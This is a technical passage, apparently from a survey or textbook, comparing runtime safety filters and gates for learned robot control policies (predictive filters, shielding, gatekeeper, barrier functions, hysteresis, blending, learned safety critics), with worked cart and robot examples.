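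Making the smallest correction at each moment does not necessarily minimize the total correction. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on their pendulum with a command that applied full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. They compared the practical filters with an ideal one that was given every future command. The ideal filter overrode the command for the first 1.8 seconds, moving the pendulum to a position from which it could follow the rest of the command unchanged. The practical filters intervened far more in total, and the differences among them were small compared with their gap from the ideal filter. No gate for a learned policy can fully match the ideal filter, because it would need the policy's future commands in advance.

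### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the recoverable set. It shows that an action is safe by finding a complete plan that begins with it and ends in a terminal set, a set of states in which engineers already know how to keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the cart, the terminal set can be every state in which it stands still without touching the wall. At each step the filter proceeds as follows:

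1. Measure the state and take the policy's proposed action.
2. Search for a sequence of N actions whose first member is as close as possible to the proposed one. The model must predict that every state along the way satisfies the constraints and that the last one lies in the terminal set.
3. Apply only the first action.
4. Search again at the next step.

The plant never has to carry out the rest of the plan. The cart can keep moving as long as it has a plan for stopping.

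If the filter has a valid plan at one step and the model is exact, it can find a valid plan at every later step. After applying the first action, it can form a new plan from the remaining N − 1 actions and one more that keeps the plant in the terminal set. The old plan also serves as a reserve if the solver runs out of time. This reserve is useful because solvers for nonlinear problems of this kind can be slow or fail without warning, as Agrawal and Panagou (2025) point out in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*.

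Suppose the cart's filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the policy always proposes +1. The filter passes the first three actions. At the fourth step, the cart is 3.06 m from the wall and moving at 3.3 m/s, with h = 0.33 m. Another step at +1 would make a collision unavoidable. The highest first action that still leaves a plan for avoiding the wall is very close to zero, so the filter lets the cart coast for one step. After that, the only remaining plan is full braking.

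The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. At its top speed of 4 m/s, the cart takes two seconds to stop, so the plan needs 20 steps for braking plus one for the policy's action. With a one-second horizon, the filter could not certify any speed above 2 m/s, however far away the wall was. In the pendulum tests of Wabersich and colleagues, lengthening the horizon from 2 steps to 20 turned the worst-performing predictive filter into the best practical filter, with a certified set about as large as the one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. However, the 20-step filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other filters.

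Disturbances can push the plant into a state from which no valid plan exists. One remedy is to let the plan break the constraints at a heavy penalty, so that the solver always returns an action and violates the constraints only when it must. Wabersich and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee that the plant will return to the certified set.

Sensor errors require an extra margin. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine the filter with an observer, a program that estimates the full state from incomplete, noisy measurements and continually updates a bound on its error. In simplified form, the bound follows eₖ₊₁ = ρeₖ + σ, where ρ is below 1 and σ comes from the largest possible disturbance. The bound settles at σ/(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.8 and σ = 2 cm the estimate can be off by up to 10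 cm, and the filter must keep the cart that much further from the wall. They prove that the constraints hold despite bounded disturbances and demonstrate the method on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper.

### Testing a backup manoeuvre

Searching over all possible plans takes a lot of computation. Several designs avoid this by choosing a single backup manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking, and simulating it to see whether it would still work.

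Model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, makes the simplest version of this check:

1. Simulate one step under the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup manoeuvre until the plant reaches a set where the backup controller can hold it.
3. If the plant satisfies all constraints along the way, apply the policy's action. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's action.

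This is a Simplex gate that checks recoverability by running simulations during operation instead of using a precomputed region. For the cart, the shield passes +1 for three steps, as the predictive filter does, but at the fourth it brakes fully instead of coasting. After 0.6 seconds the cart has slowed enough for one more step at +1, and the shield then brakes for another 1.1 seconds until the cart stops 1 cm from the wall. The cart stays safe, but it alternates between accelerating and braking hard, which wears out machinery and unsettles passengers.

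Later versions address two problems. The first is that the backup manoeuvre takes no account of the task, so it may undo the policy's progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same test but replaces the backup action with a short plan through recoverable states, chosen using the learned policy's own estimates of future reward. The second problem is random disturbances, which Li and Bastani (2019) address in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*. They simulate many disturbed runs to estimate a tube around the planned path that the plant is very likely to stay inside, then require the whole tube to be safe. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

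The gatekeeper design also simulates the policy followed by the backup, but it tries different times for switching between them. It starts with the longest time it considers, perhaps several seconds, and shortens it until it finds a trajectory that satisfies the constraints and ends safely. If it finds one, the policy keeps control, and the gate need not repeat the search at every step. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The method only simulates trajectories and does not solve an optimization problem.

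Trying later switching times helps when the policy is about to resolve the danger. Suppose the cart's backup controller brakes at only 1 m/s². At 3 m from the wall and 3 m/s, it would need 4.5 m to stop, so a shield would reject any action the policy proposed. But if the policy is about to brake at 2 m/s² for one second, the cart will then be 1 m from the wall at 1 m/s, and the backup can stop it in half a metre, so gatekeeper leaves the policy in control.

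This flexibility weakens one of the main attractions of a gate, because safety then depends on the learned policy behaving predictably and running on time, whereas a shield needs only the proposed action. For the first 0.63 seconds of that manoeuvre, the backup could not save the cart if the policy failed to brake as simulated. The prediction is unreliable for a human pilot and for a policy that draws its actions at random, as most do during training. The gate can reduce the problem by storing the simulated actions and replaying them if the policy deviates, though they become less accurate as disturbances accumulate.

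Backup barrier functions instead use the simulation to compute h, which is again the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The filter then solves a quadratic program like the one above, with a constraint for each of many points along the simulated manoeuvre, and applies the nearest action that satisfies them all. It never has to apply the backup controller's own action. Wabersich and colleagues show an application in which a human flies a racing drone at 100 km/h and the filter keeps it inside a boundary using only the drone's onboard sensors and computer.

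### Comparing the three backup designs

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, April 2026) compares model predictive shielding, gatekeeper and backup barrier functions by the states in which each leaves the original controller's action unchanged. It proves that, given the same model and backup manoeuvre, gatekeeper leaves the action unchanged in every state where shielding does. Shielding tests a switch to the backup after exactly one step, and gatekeeper includes that switching time among those it tests, so it finds a valid trajectory whenever shielding does.

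The relation to backup barrier functions is weaker. If the barrier filter would leave the controller's output unchanged in a state and in all recoverable states near it, gatekeeper also accepts the controller in that state. This is because the controller can run unaltered for at least a short time while the plant stays recoverable, and gatekeeper can then validly switch to the backup. At the edge of the region where the barrier filter is inactive, there may be no such period, so the proof does not cover those states.

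Kim and colleagues then ran two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot has to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup manoeuvre is to drive there and wait. In the second, a car keeps its lane on a five-lane highway, and its backup manoeuvre is to move to a designated lane further across.

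| | gatekeeper | Shielding | Backup barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: original controller kept | 87.5% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | Yes | No | No |
| Hallway: average computing time | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms in parallel) | 1.3 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Highway: original controller kept | 100% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: average computing time | 3.6 ms (3.0 ms in parallel) | 2.6 ms | 27.9 ms |

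With shielding or the backup barrier, the robot in the hallway retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, and never got past it. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then left when gatekeeper computed that it could still reach safety later. On the highway, shielding and the backup barrier made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because their safety test was whether the backup manoeuvre would remain possible.

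These results are averages over five trials per task. The original controllers were conventional ones that follow a line or a lane smoothly, not learned policies. This suits gatekeeper, because its advantage comes from predicting the controller several seconds ahead. The experiments do not show how much of that advantage would remain with a policy that behaves erratically. Dimitra Panagou, a co-author, also helped develop gatekeeper. None of this affects the proof, but it might affect the size of the advantage. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if its search covers too short a time, and that a poor backup manoeuvre worsens the performance of all three designs.

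### Letting the policy choose among certified controllers

Engineers can instead build a library of controllers that are all safe under a single certificate and let the learned policy choose only among them. The plant stays within the certified set whichever controller the policy chooses, so there is no need to check actions at run time.

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to a simulated four-rotor aircraft that flies to a point and hovers there. The policy chooses from a library of 81 controllers that correct errors with different strengths. It picks one every tenth of a second based on z, the aircraft's deviations from its planned path. The certificate is V(z) = zᵀPz. On an ideal model, every controller in the library decreases V at the boundary of the certified set, so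 the aircraft can't leave the set even if the policy switches controllers at random.

Switching between two stable controllers can make a plant unstable, because each may temporarily increase the deviations that the other was reducing. The library therefore needs a single matrix P that satisfies AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every controller i, where Aᵢ describes the aircraft under controller i and Q is a positive-definite matrix. This inequality ensures that V shrinks when the path places no further demands on the aircraft.

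In 40 test scenarios, the policy's hovering error was 17.9% (about 2.4 mm) lower than with a fixed controller from the middle of the library. In another 700 flights from more demanding starting states, some with the controller chosen at random, the aircraft never left the certified set.

Tsai and colleagues also trained a policy on a second library of 81 controllers, each stable by itself, for which their calculation found no common certificate. This policy performed well under normal conditions, but when sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, it kept the aircraft safe in only 2% of flights, compared with 100% for the policy trained on the certified library. The certificate may not explain this difference, because the second library also contained both stronger and weaker controllers than the first, and strong corrections generally tolerate delay poorly. The certificate also does not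 cover delay, and at 100 milliseconds every policy failed.

The guarantee covers only deviation from the planned path, so the aircraft can still hit an obstacle on that path. The policy can also do only what some controller in the library would do, which limits how much it can gain from learning. In a wind of 2 m/s, the policy reached the target on time in 82% of flights, while the fixed controller always did.

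### Matching the design to the plant

How far ahead a gate can usefully predict depends on the quality of its model. In the hallway, each of gatekeeper's checks covered up to 22 seconds, 10 under the original controller and 12 under the backup. If the obstacle moved 2% faster than predicted over those 22 seconds, it would end up 1.3 m past its predicted position. A barrier filter uses the model only to calculate how h is changing now, so prediction errors have less time to build up, but constructing h still requires a good enough model. When no good model exists, a Simplex gate may be the only practical choice, because engineers can establish where the fallback works by testing it on the real machine.

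Computing time matters most for fast plants. If a pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, a search that takes 10 is too slow, but a single formula or a small quadratic program easily finishes in time. A slow chemical process, where minutes may pass between decisions, allows enough time for a predictive filter with a long horizon. A gate has to deliver every answer before its deadline, and optimization times can vary widely, so the average time is not enough to judge by. Simulating a fixed backup manoeuvre takes a more predictable amount of time than searching for a new plan.

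Predictive filters and backup-based gates also need a terminal set, meaning a set of states in which the plant can safely remain. A wheeled robot can usually just stop, though not on a railway crossing. The terminal set can also be a repeating motion, such as an aircraft's holding circle, and it may require continuous control, as with an upright pendulum. If engineers cannot identify such a set, they need a barrier function or a value function whose certified set does not depend on one.

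The choice between correcting and replacing depends on how much harm an interruption does. A delivery robot that slows down for twelve seconds arrives a little late, so the simplicity of a Simplex gate may be worth the delay. If a sudden switch could ruin a batch of product or throw a passenger forward, a filter that makes small, early corrections is better, even though it intervenes more often. If the backup manoeuvre abandons the task, as in the hallway, the plant may need a gate that can predict what happens after the moment of danger.

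Engineers can combine designs. Wabersich and colleagues describe systems, including a four-legged robot, in which a slow predictive controller plans several steps ahead and a fast barrier filter corrects each command before it reaches the motors. The predictive controller can run slowly because the barrier filter still checks every command between its updates.

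## Setting the threshold and the way back

A gate that waits until h reaches zero acts too late. At h = 0 the cart can avoid the wall only if it brakes fully and immediately, but the gate reads its sensors at intervals and the brakes take time to respond. Until they do, the policy's last action stays in effect. Engineers therefore set the threshold above zero, so that the gate intervenes while the cart still has room to stop. They also need a rule for returning control to the learned policy, because a plant that stays on its fallback controller gains nothing from that policy.

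### How much margin the cart needs

Suppose the gate checks the cart every 0.05 seconds and the brakes respond 0.15 seconds after a command. If the cart crosses the threshold just after a check, 0.2 seconds pass before it starts to brake, and the policy may accelerate at 2 m/s² all that time. From 3 m/s, the cart covers 0.64 m and reaches 3.4 m/s. Its stopping distance grows from 2.25 m to 2.89 m, which is another 0.64 m, so h falls by 1.28 m in total. From 1 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.48 m. For a delay of τ seconds, the formula is

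margin = 2vτ + aτ²

as long as the cart does not reach its top speed during the delay.

No constant threshold suits both 1 m/s and 3 m/s. With a threshold of 0.48 m, a cart travelling at 3 m/s hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. With a threshold of 1.28 m, a cart travelling at 1 m/s has to start braking 1.53 m from the wall, although 0.73 m would be enough. A threshold of 1.28 m is also too small for some speeds, because the required margin peaks at 1.52 m at 3.6 m/s.

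The threshold should therefore depend on speed. Alternatively, the gate can predict the worst state the cart could reach in 0.2 seconds and check that h is still at least zero there. This needs no separate formula for the margin, and the prediction can account for commands still on their way to the motor. If all of those commands are to coast, h will fall by only 0.6 m at 3 m/s.

Besides delay, the margin in the table accounts for errors in the measured state and the brake model, and for a slope that pushes the cart towards the wall.

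| Source | Assumed bound | Margin at 3 m/s | Margin at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval and actuator delay | 0.05 s + 0.15 s | 1.28 m | 0.48 m |
| Estimation error | 0.1 m in distance, 0.1 m/s in speed | 0.25 m | 0.15 m |
| Model error | Brakes deliver 1.8 m/s², not 2 | 0.25 m | 0.03 m |
| Disturbance | Slope adds 0.5 m/s² towards the wall | 0.75 m | 0.08 m |
| Sum of the rows above | | 2.53 m | 0.74 m |
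| All of them at once | | 3.50 m | 1.10 m |

Adding up the separate margins gives too small a total because the errors compound. In the last row, the cart is moving faster than the gate's estimate and gains more speed on the slope during the delay. It then has to lose that speed with weak brakes while the slope still pushes it forward. A guarantee has to cover this combination if every part lies within the stated bounds.

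Halving the delay to 0.1 seconds reduces the combined margin at 3 m/s from 3.50 m to about 2.49 m, while perfect sensors alone would reduce it much less. When h is a learned function, the margin must also cover errors in h, and engineers have to calibrate that allowance from data.

### Robust barrier conditions

A barrier filter can build some of these margins into its condition. Suppose an unknown disturbance w adds to the plant's motion, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, and its size never exceeds w̄. The robust condition is

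∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h(x)‖w̄ ≥ −α(h(x))

The first term is the rate at which h would change without the disturbance. The second is the fastest rate at which the disturbance could lower h, which is the steepness of h multiplied by the largest disturbance. The right-hand side is the same permitted rate of decrease as before. If the inequality holds, h falls no faster than permitted for any disturbance within the bound.

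On the slope, the disturbance acts only on the cart's speed, and the second term is (v/a) × 0.5, or 0.75 m/s at a speed of 3 m/s. At 4 m from the wall with γ = 1, this lowers the highest permitted action from −0.83 to −1.33 m/s². The gate therefore acts earlier, but the old h is still not a valid barrier, because at h = 0 the condition would require −2.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer must also rebuild h for a net braking of 1.5 m/s², which gives h = d − v²/3. The limit is then −1.5 m/s² at 4 m and −2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, at h = 0.

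Measurement error needs a different correction, because the gate evaluates every term at the wrong state. If the estimate x̂ lies within a distance ε of the true state, it is enough to require

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L₁ bounds how much the sum of the terms without the action, ∇h·f + α(h), can change per unit of error in the state. L₂ does the same for ∇h·g, the influence of the action on h. L₂ is multiplied by the size of the action because an error in that influence matters more when the action is large. A larger correction therefore also increases the amount subtracted, which offsets part of its benefit, and if ε is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. A gate that must handle both problems subtracts both terms, using the steepest slope of h within ε of the estimate.

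For the cart, the gate can test the worst state consistent with the measurements. If the measurements are 4 m and 3 m/s, with the errors in the table, the worst state is 3.9 m and 3.1 m/s, and the limit drops from −0.83 to −1.03 m/s².

The error bound can change over time. In the earlier example based on the predictive filter of Brunke and colleagues, an initial uncertainty of 50 cm takes ten steps to shrink to about 14 cm, and the bound eventually settles at 10 cm. A gate therefore needs its widest margin just after start-up. Their observer can also update the bound from each new measurement, increasing it when the measurement disagrees with the prediction. The updated bound accounts for noise within the assumed limits, but not for a sensor that fails silently.

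A wider margin may not help if the action's effect is uncertain. Noren and colleagues give an example in which the same action moves the safety index in opposite directions under two possible models. If a cart's motor might be wired backwards, for instance, no single command brakes it under both wirings. They prove that a safe action exists if the action always has some influence and the directions of that influence under any two possible models are always less than a right angle apart, by at least a fixed amount. Pushing against any one of these directions then lowers the index under all the models. A machine with weak brakes also needs a check that it can produce the required action.

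### Returning control

If the gate uses the same threshold to take control from the policy and to give it back, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The fallback controller moves the plant just inside the threshold, the policy pushes it out again, and the gate may switch at every check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that barrier filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off. The jerky commands wear out actuators and reduce performance.

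Hysteresis prevents repeated switching between controllers by setting a stricter threshold for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it. If the fallback controller's recoverable region is xᵀPx ≤ 1, the gate might switch to the fallback when xᵀPx rises to 0.8 and return control only when it falls to 0.5. Noise that moves the value by 0.1 then cannot cause repeated switching.

The return test must use a quantity that improves while the fallback is in control. For the cart, h would be a poor choice because it stays constant under full braking. A gate that required h to rise by 0.3 m would never return control to the learned controller, even after the cart had stopped. The difference between h and the speed-dependent margin works better because the margin shrinks as the cart slows.

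A minimum dwell time instead keeps the fallback in control for a fixed period after each switch. It needs no second threshold, but the period stays the same however quickly the plant recovers, which is probably why the delivery robot described earlier lost its speed advantage.

The cart also shows how frequent switching between two stable controllers can make a plant unstable. Suppose both controllers hold the cart at a target point away from the wall. At a distance x from the target, a stiff controller pulls the cart back with an acceleration of 4x and a soft one with an acceleration of x. Both also apply a little damping, so under either one alone the cart's swings would shrink until it stopped.

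Without damping, the cart passes the target at 0.2 m/s when released 0.1 m away under the stiff controller. If the gate now switches to the soft controller, the cart travels 0.2 m to the other side before it stops. If the gate then switches back to the stiff controller, and to the soft one again at the target, the next swing reaches 0.4 m. The swings grow because the stiff controller builds up speed that the soft one is slow to remove. Even if damping takes away a tenth of the speed on the way in and a tenth of the distance on the way out, each swing is 62% larger than the one before.

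Each switch to the stiff controller at the end of a swing quadruples the stored energy. If damping reduces the energy to a quarter in about three seconds, the oscillation dies out when the gate leaves more than three seconds between these switches. This is the theoretical reason for a dwell time. The other remedy is for all the controllers to share one certificate, as in the aircraft library of Tsai and colleagues.

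Both remedies assume that each controller is stable by itself, which nobody has shown for a typical learned policy. They can justify switching among fallback controllers. When the gate switches between a learned policy and a fallback, safety still depends on switching to the fallback while it can recover the plant.

### Blending instead of switching

A gate can also change controllers gradually. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the two actions:

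u = (1 − λ)u_policy + λu_safe

The weight λ on the safe action is 0 well inside the certified region and 1 at its boundary. If safety varies linearly between the two actions, the smallest sufficient weight is s/(s + r), where the policy's action misses the safety requirement by s and the safe action exceeds it by r. For the cart at 4 m and 3 m/s, the barrier limit is −0.83 m/s². The policy's action of +1 misses it by 1.83 and full braking exceeds it by 1.17, so λ must be at least 0.61.

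The full version of this formula also allows for the randomness of the policy's actions, which is hard to estimate reliably during learning. Their system, AutoSafe, therefore uses a fixed family of curves:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary, and p controls how late the blending starts. At m = 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 but 0.08 for p = 5. AutoSafe learns p along with the policy. Blending also reduces the random variation the policy adds to its actions to explore, multiplying its standard deviation by 1 − λ.

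The curve does not guarantee that a blended action is safe. With λ = 0.38, the cart in the example would brake at only 0.13 m/s², well short of the barrier limit. Blending can also combine two safe actions into a dangerous one. If the policy steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues also warn that blended controllers can cancel each other out or leave the system at an unintended resting point.

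AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard switch. When its monitor detects an imminent violation, λ jumps to 1 and the safe controller takes over. The formal protection comes from this switch, which needs the same allowance for delay and error as any other. Blending reduces how often the plant comes close enough to a violation to trigger the switch.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a conventional Simplex switch on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. AutoSafe recorded no violations. The Simplex switch recorded none in cart-pole balancing or glucose control, an average of 0.2 with a four-legged robot, and an average of 50 with a quadrotor, where the count varied widely between runs. Both designs use the same kind of monitor and safe controller, so AutoSafe's earlier intervention probably explains the difference. When the researchers moved the switching threshold, a larger margin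 made both designs more cautious and a smaller one led to more violations, as expected. AutoSafe also kept a real cart-pole safe during training, running 50 times a second on a small embedded computer.

### A robot with two fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested how far ahead a Simplex gate has to look when the real machine differs from the model. A delivery robot must again stay within 1 m of its path, but it now has two fallback controllers, a slower one that can recover from a larger region and a faster one that returns to the path sooner.

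The researchers computed in advance where each fallback can recover the robot, with separate regions for different path curvatures. During operation, the gate uses only the regions for the curvatures just ahead, which leaves the policy more freedom than a single region for every possible bend. Every 0.05 seconds, the gate works as follows:

1. Predict the state that the policy's action would lead to.
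2. If at least one fallback could recover the robot from there, apply the action and remember the fastest fallback that could.
3. Otherwise, switch to the fallback remembered from the last successful check.
4. During the recovery, change to a faster fallback once the robot is inside that controller's region.
5. Return control to the policy when xᵀPx falls to a set fraction of its value at the edge of an inner region.

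The gate can change only to a faster fallback during a recovery, so it cannot alternate between the two.

In the first stage, the simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation. In each run, the researchers reversed the active controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, although the largest deviation, 0.98 m, was only just inside it. With both fallbacks available, the robot strayed further on average before the gate intervened (0.44 m) than with either alone (0.41 m and 0.39 m).

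Those equations assume that the robot can change its speed and turning rate instantly. The second stage used Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator, and added wheel slip, sensor noise and position updates only once a second. The third stage used the real robot on circular paths. The table gives the largest deviation for each prediction time.

| Prediction time | Model equations | Gazebo, one fallback | Real robot, one fallback | Real robot, both fallbacks |
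|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

In Gazebo, ten steps kept the robot within the 1 m limit, even on a wavy path with both fallbacks, where the largest deviation was 0.89 m. On the real robot, ten steps were enough with either fallback alone, but with both available the robot broke the limit three times, each time when the gate switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Every configuration stayed within the limit only with 15 steps. The second fallback gave the policy more freedom, but it also added a switch that depended on the model's accuracy.

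The longer prediction works like the cart's speed-dependent threshold. It makes the gate act as if its response took half a second or more, which covers effects the equations leave out. But the researchers found the horizon by trial and error, so the formal guarantee does not extend to the real robot. They propose adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model used for the safety calculation.

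The hysteresis setting mattered much less. Returning control at 80%, 90% or 100% of the inner region's edge had no systematic effect in Gazebo, probably because that region lies well inside the one that triggers the gate. The researchers argue that this design makes a dwell time unnecessary. But their stability argument applies to the certified fallbacks, so the robot still depends on the check at every step after the return.

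Finally, they let a neural network trained on recorded human driving steer the robot along an urban route, with a horizon of 12 steps. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the gate intervened about once per run for roughly a second. Three runs are too few to show that 12 steps are enough, especially since a 10-step horizon had failed in the harder tests. The gate's calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, so the main drawback of a longer horizon would be less freedom for the policy rather than more computing time.

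### Gating on expected performance

A gate can also check whether the policy is making progress. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) considers plants that must reach a goal region and stay there. Its fallback controller provably does this, but inefficiently. The gate, CALF-Wrapper, uses the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the policy will still collect from a given state.

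The gate stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step it follows these rules:

1. Inside the goal region, use the fallback.
2. Elsewhere, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference by at least ν, use the policy and raise the reference to the new estimate.
3. Otherwise, use the policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback the rest of the time.

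The proof shows that the policy acts only a finite number of times. The gate caps the critic's estimate, so the estimate can rise by ν only a limited number of times. If it starts at −20, cannot exceed 0, and ν is 0.05, rule 2 can select the policy at most 400 times. The probabilities in rule 3 must have a finite sum. If they start at 1 and shrink by 1% per step, they add up to 100, so this rule selects the policy at most about 100 times on average. After the last of these steps, only the fallback acts, and it takes the plant to the goal from wherever the policy has left it, so the combined system approaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback alone.

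This reasoning holds even if the critic is inaccurate. In simulation, Malaniya and colleagues added random errors of up to 200 times ν to the critic's estimates, and the plant still reached the goal in every trial. Performance, however, does depend on the critic and the policy. On a simulated underwater vehicle, a cautious setting called Guarded scored −498 with a well-trained policy, compared with −539 for the policy alone and −660 for the fallback alone. With a poorly trained policy, the same setting still reached the goal in all 100 trials but scored −1,889, far worse than the fallback alone.

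The main guarantee does not limit how long the vehicle takes to reach its goal. With the poorly trained policy and the most permissive setting, the vehicle reached its goal within the allowed 1,500 steps in only 10% of trials. A further theorem gives probability bounds on the time taken, but it requires stronger assumptions about the fallback and the critic.

The guarantee also does not cover safety constraints. If the cart's goal were a point near the wall, the critic's estimate could keep rising while the policy drove too fast to stop before the wall, and CALF-Wrapper would let it continue. Malaniya and colleagues leave combining goal-reaching and constraint guarantees to future work. One approach would be to put a safety filter after the wrapper. The argument for reaching the goal would still hold if the filter never changed the fallback's actions, because the wrapper eventually uses only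 those.

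## When the safety measure is itself learned

CALF-Wrapper still brings the plant to its goal when its critic is wrong, because the fallback controller eventually takes over. A gate that uses a neural network to judge safety lacks this protection. If the network rates a dangerous action as safe, the gate lets it through. Engineers take this risk because, for many machines, they can neither derive a safety measure by hand nor compute one on a grid.

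### Machines without a formula

A four-legged robot with three motors in each leg has twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds, plus the motion of its body, which is far too many variables for a grid. Its feet also strike the ground and slip, which changes the equations of motion from one moment to the next. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting model errors and the heavy computation as one reason earlier legged robots avoided obstacles only at low speeds, usually below 1 m/s. The robot also detects obstacles with a camera, and no designer can write h as a formula in the pixels of an image.

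Soft robots cause similar trouble. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) worked with a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The controller can heat the coils but must wait for them to cool, and the researchers found no usable equation linking the current to the bend.

Sometimes even the constraint is hard to write down. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating, which competent drivers avoid although few could define it as a set of distances and speeds.

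### Barrier functions, critics and reachability values

A neural barrier function is a network that replaces a hand-derived h. Training penalizes outputs that are too low in states labelled safe, outputs that are too high in states labelled unsafe, and recorded safe actions that fail the barrier condition. Yang and Sibai obtain the labels by comparing an expert's demonstrations with a reference controller that ignores safety, and they infer that states are unsafe if the controller enters them but the expert does not. In four simulated tasks, the resulting filters performed about as well as filters trained with the true labels. If the expert avoids a harmless region for some other reason, the network also classifies that region as unsafe, which reduces performance but not safety.

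A gate that uses a neural barrier function still needs a model of the plant at run time, because it must work out how an action would change h. A safety critic avoids the need for this model by taking the state and the action as inputs and estimating how safe the future will be after that action. For the cart, an exact critic could output the value of h that each action leads to after 0.1 seconds, and the gate would only have to compare that value with its threshold.

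He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learn such a function from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state x, an action u and the next state x′. With the sign reversed to match the cart's, the function must satisfy

Q(x, u) = min{ margin(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

This is the backward calculation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, applied to recorded data instead of a grid. The equation has several solutions. He, Shi and colleagues prove that every exact solution that accepts at least one action somewhere is a valid certificate, and that one of them covers the whole viability kernel. But a trained network only approximates a solution, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee for the version trained by reinforcement learning, because its error could be any size. They do prove safety for a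 version that learns from a known-safe expert controller, if the error has a known bound and the constraints are tightened to match.

A learned reachability value estimates V from the state alone. It can describe the best outcome that any sequence of actions could achieve, or the outcome of following one particular policy. The categories overlap, since the function that He, Shi and colleagues learn is a barrier function, a critic and a reachability value.

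Engineers can also keep a hand-built safety measure and learn only the model of the plant. Zhao, He and Liu's safeguard predicts the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The gate adds a margin proportional to that uncertainty to the predicted safety index, so the margin is largest where data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues prove that a safe action always exists with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. But the proof requires closely spaced samples throughout the state space, so the number of samples needed grows with the number of state variables much as the number of points in a grid does.

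### How a safety critic gates an action

Sue and colleagues train their critic by reinforcement learning with a reward for safety alone. The gate then works as follows:

1. Take the policy's proposed action.
2. Compute the critic's value Q for the current state and that action.
3. If Q is above a threshold ε, apply the action.
4. Otherwise, apply the action with the highest Q.

The critic therefore also serves as the fallback controller. This is convenient, but one error in the critic can cause it both to accept a bad action and to choose a bad replacement.

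The reward has to distinguish recoverable states from states that are still harmless but certain to end in an accident. Each safe step adds between 0 and 1, with more for being further from danger. Sue and colleagues set the penalty for entering the unsafe region at step t to 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty if the accident were some way off. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed penalty of 100, the rewards before a certain crash after 70 steps can add up to about 50.5, while the crash subtracts only 49.5, so the starting state has a positive value and appears safe. With the scaled penalty, the crash subtracts the full 100 and the total is about −49.5.

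With this reward, the exact value is positive in every recoverable state and negative in every lost one, so ε = 0 is the correct threshold. Sue and colleagues prove that a gate using the exact critic keeps the system inside the recoverable set. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't hold for a learned critic and compensate by raising ε. The raised threshold is hard to interpret because Q measures discounted reward. A threshold of 0.5 m on the cart's h means half a metre of spare braking distance, but a threshold of 90 on Q can't be read as a physical margin in this way.

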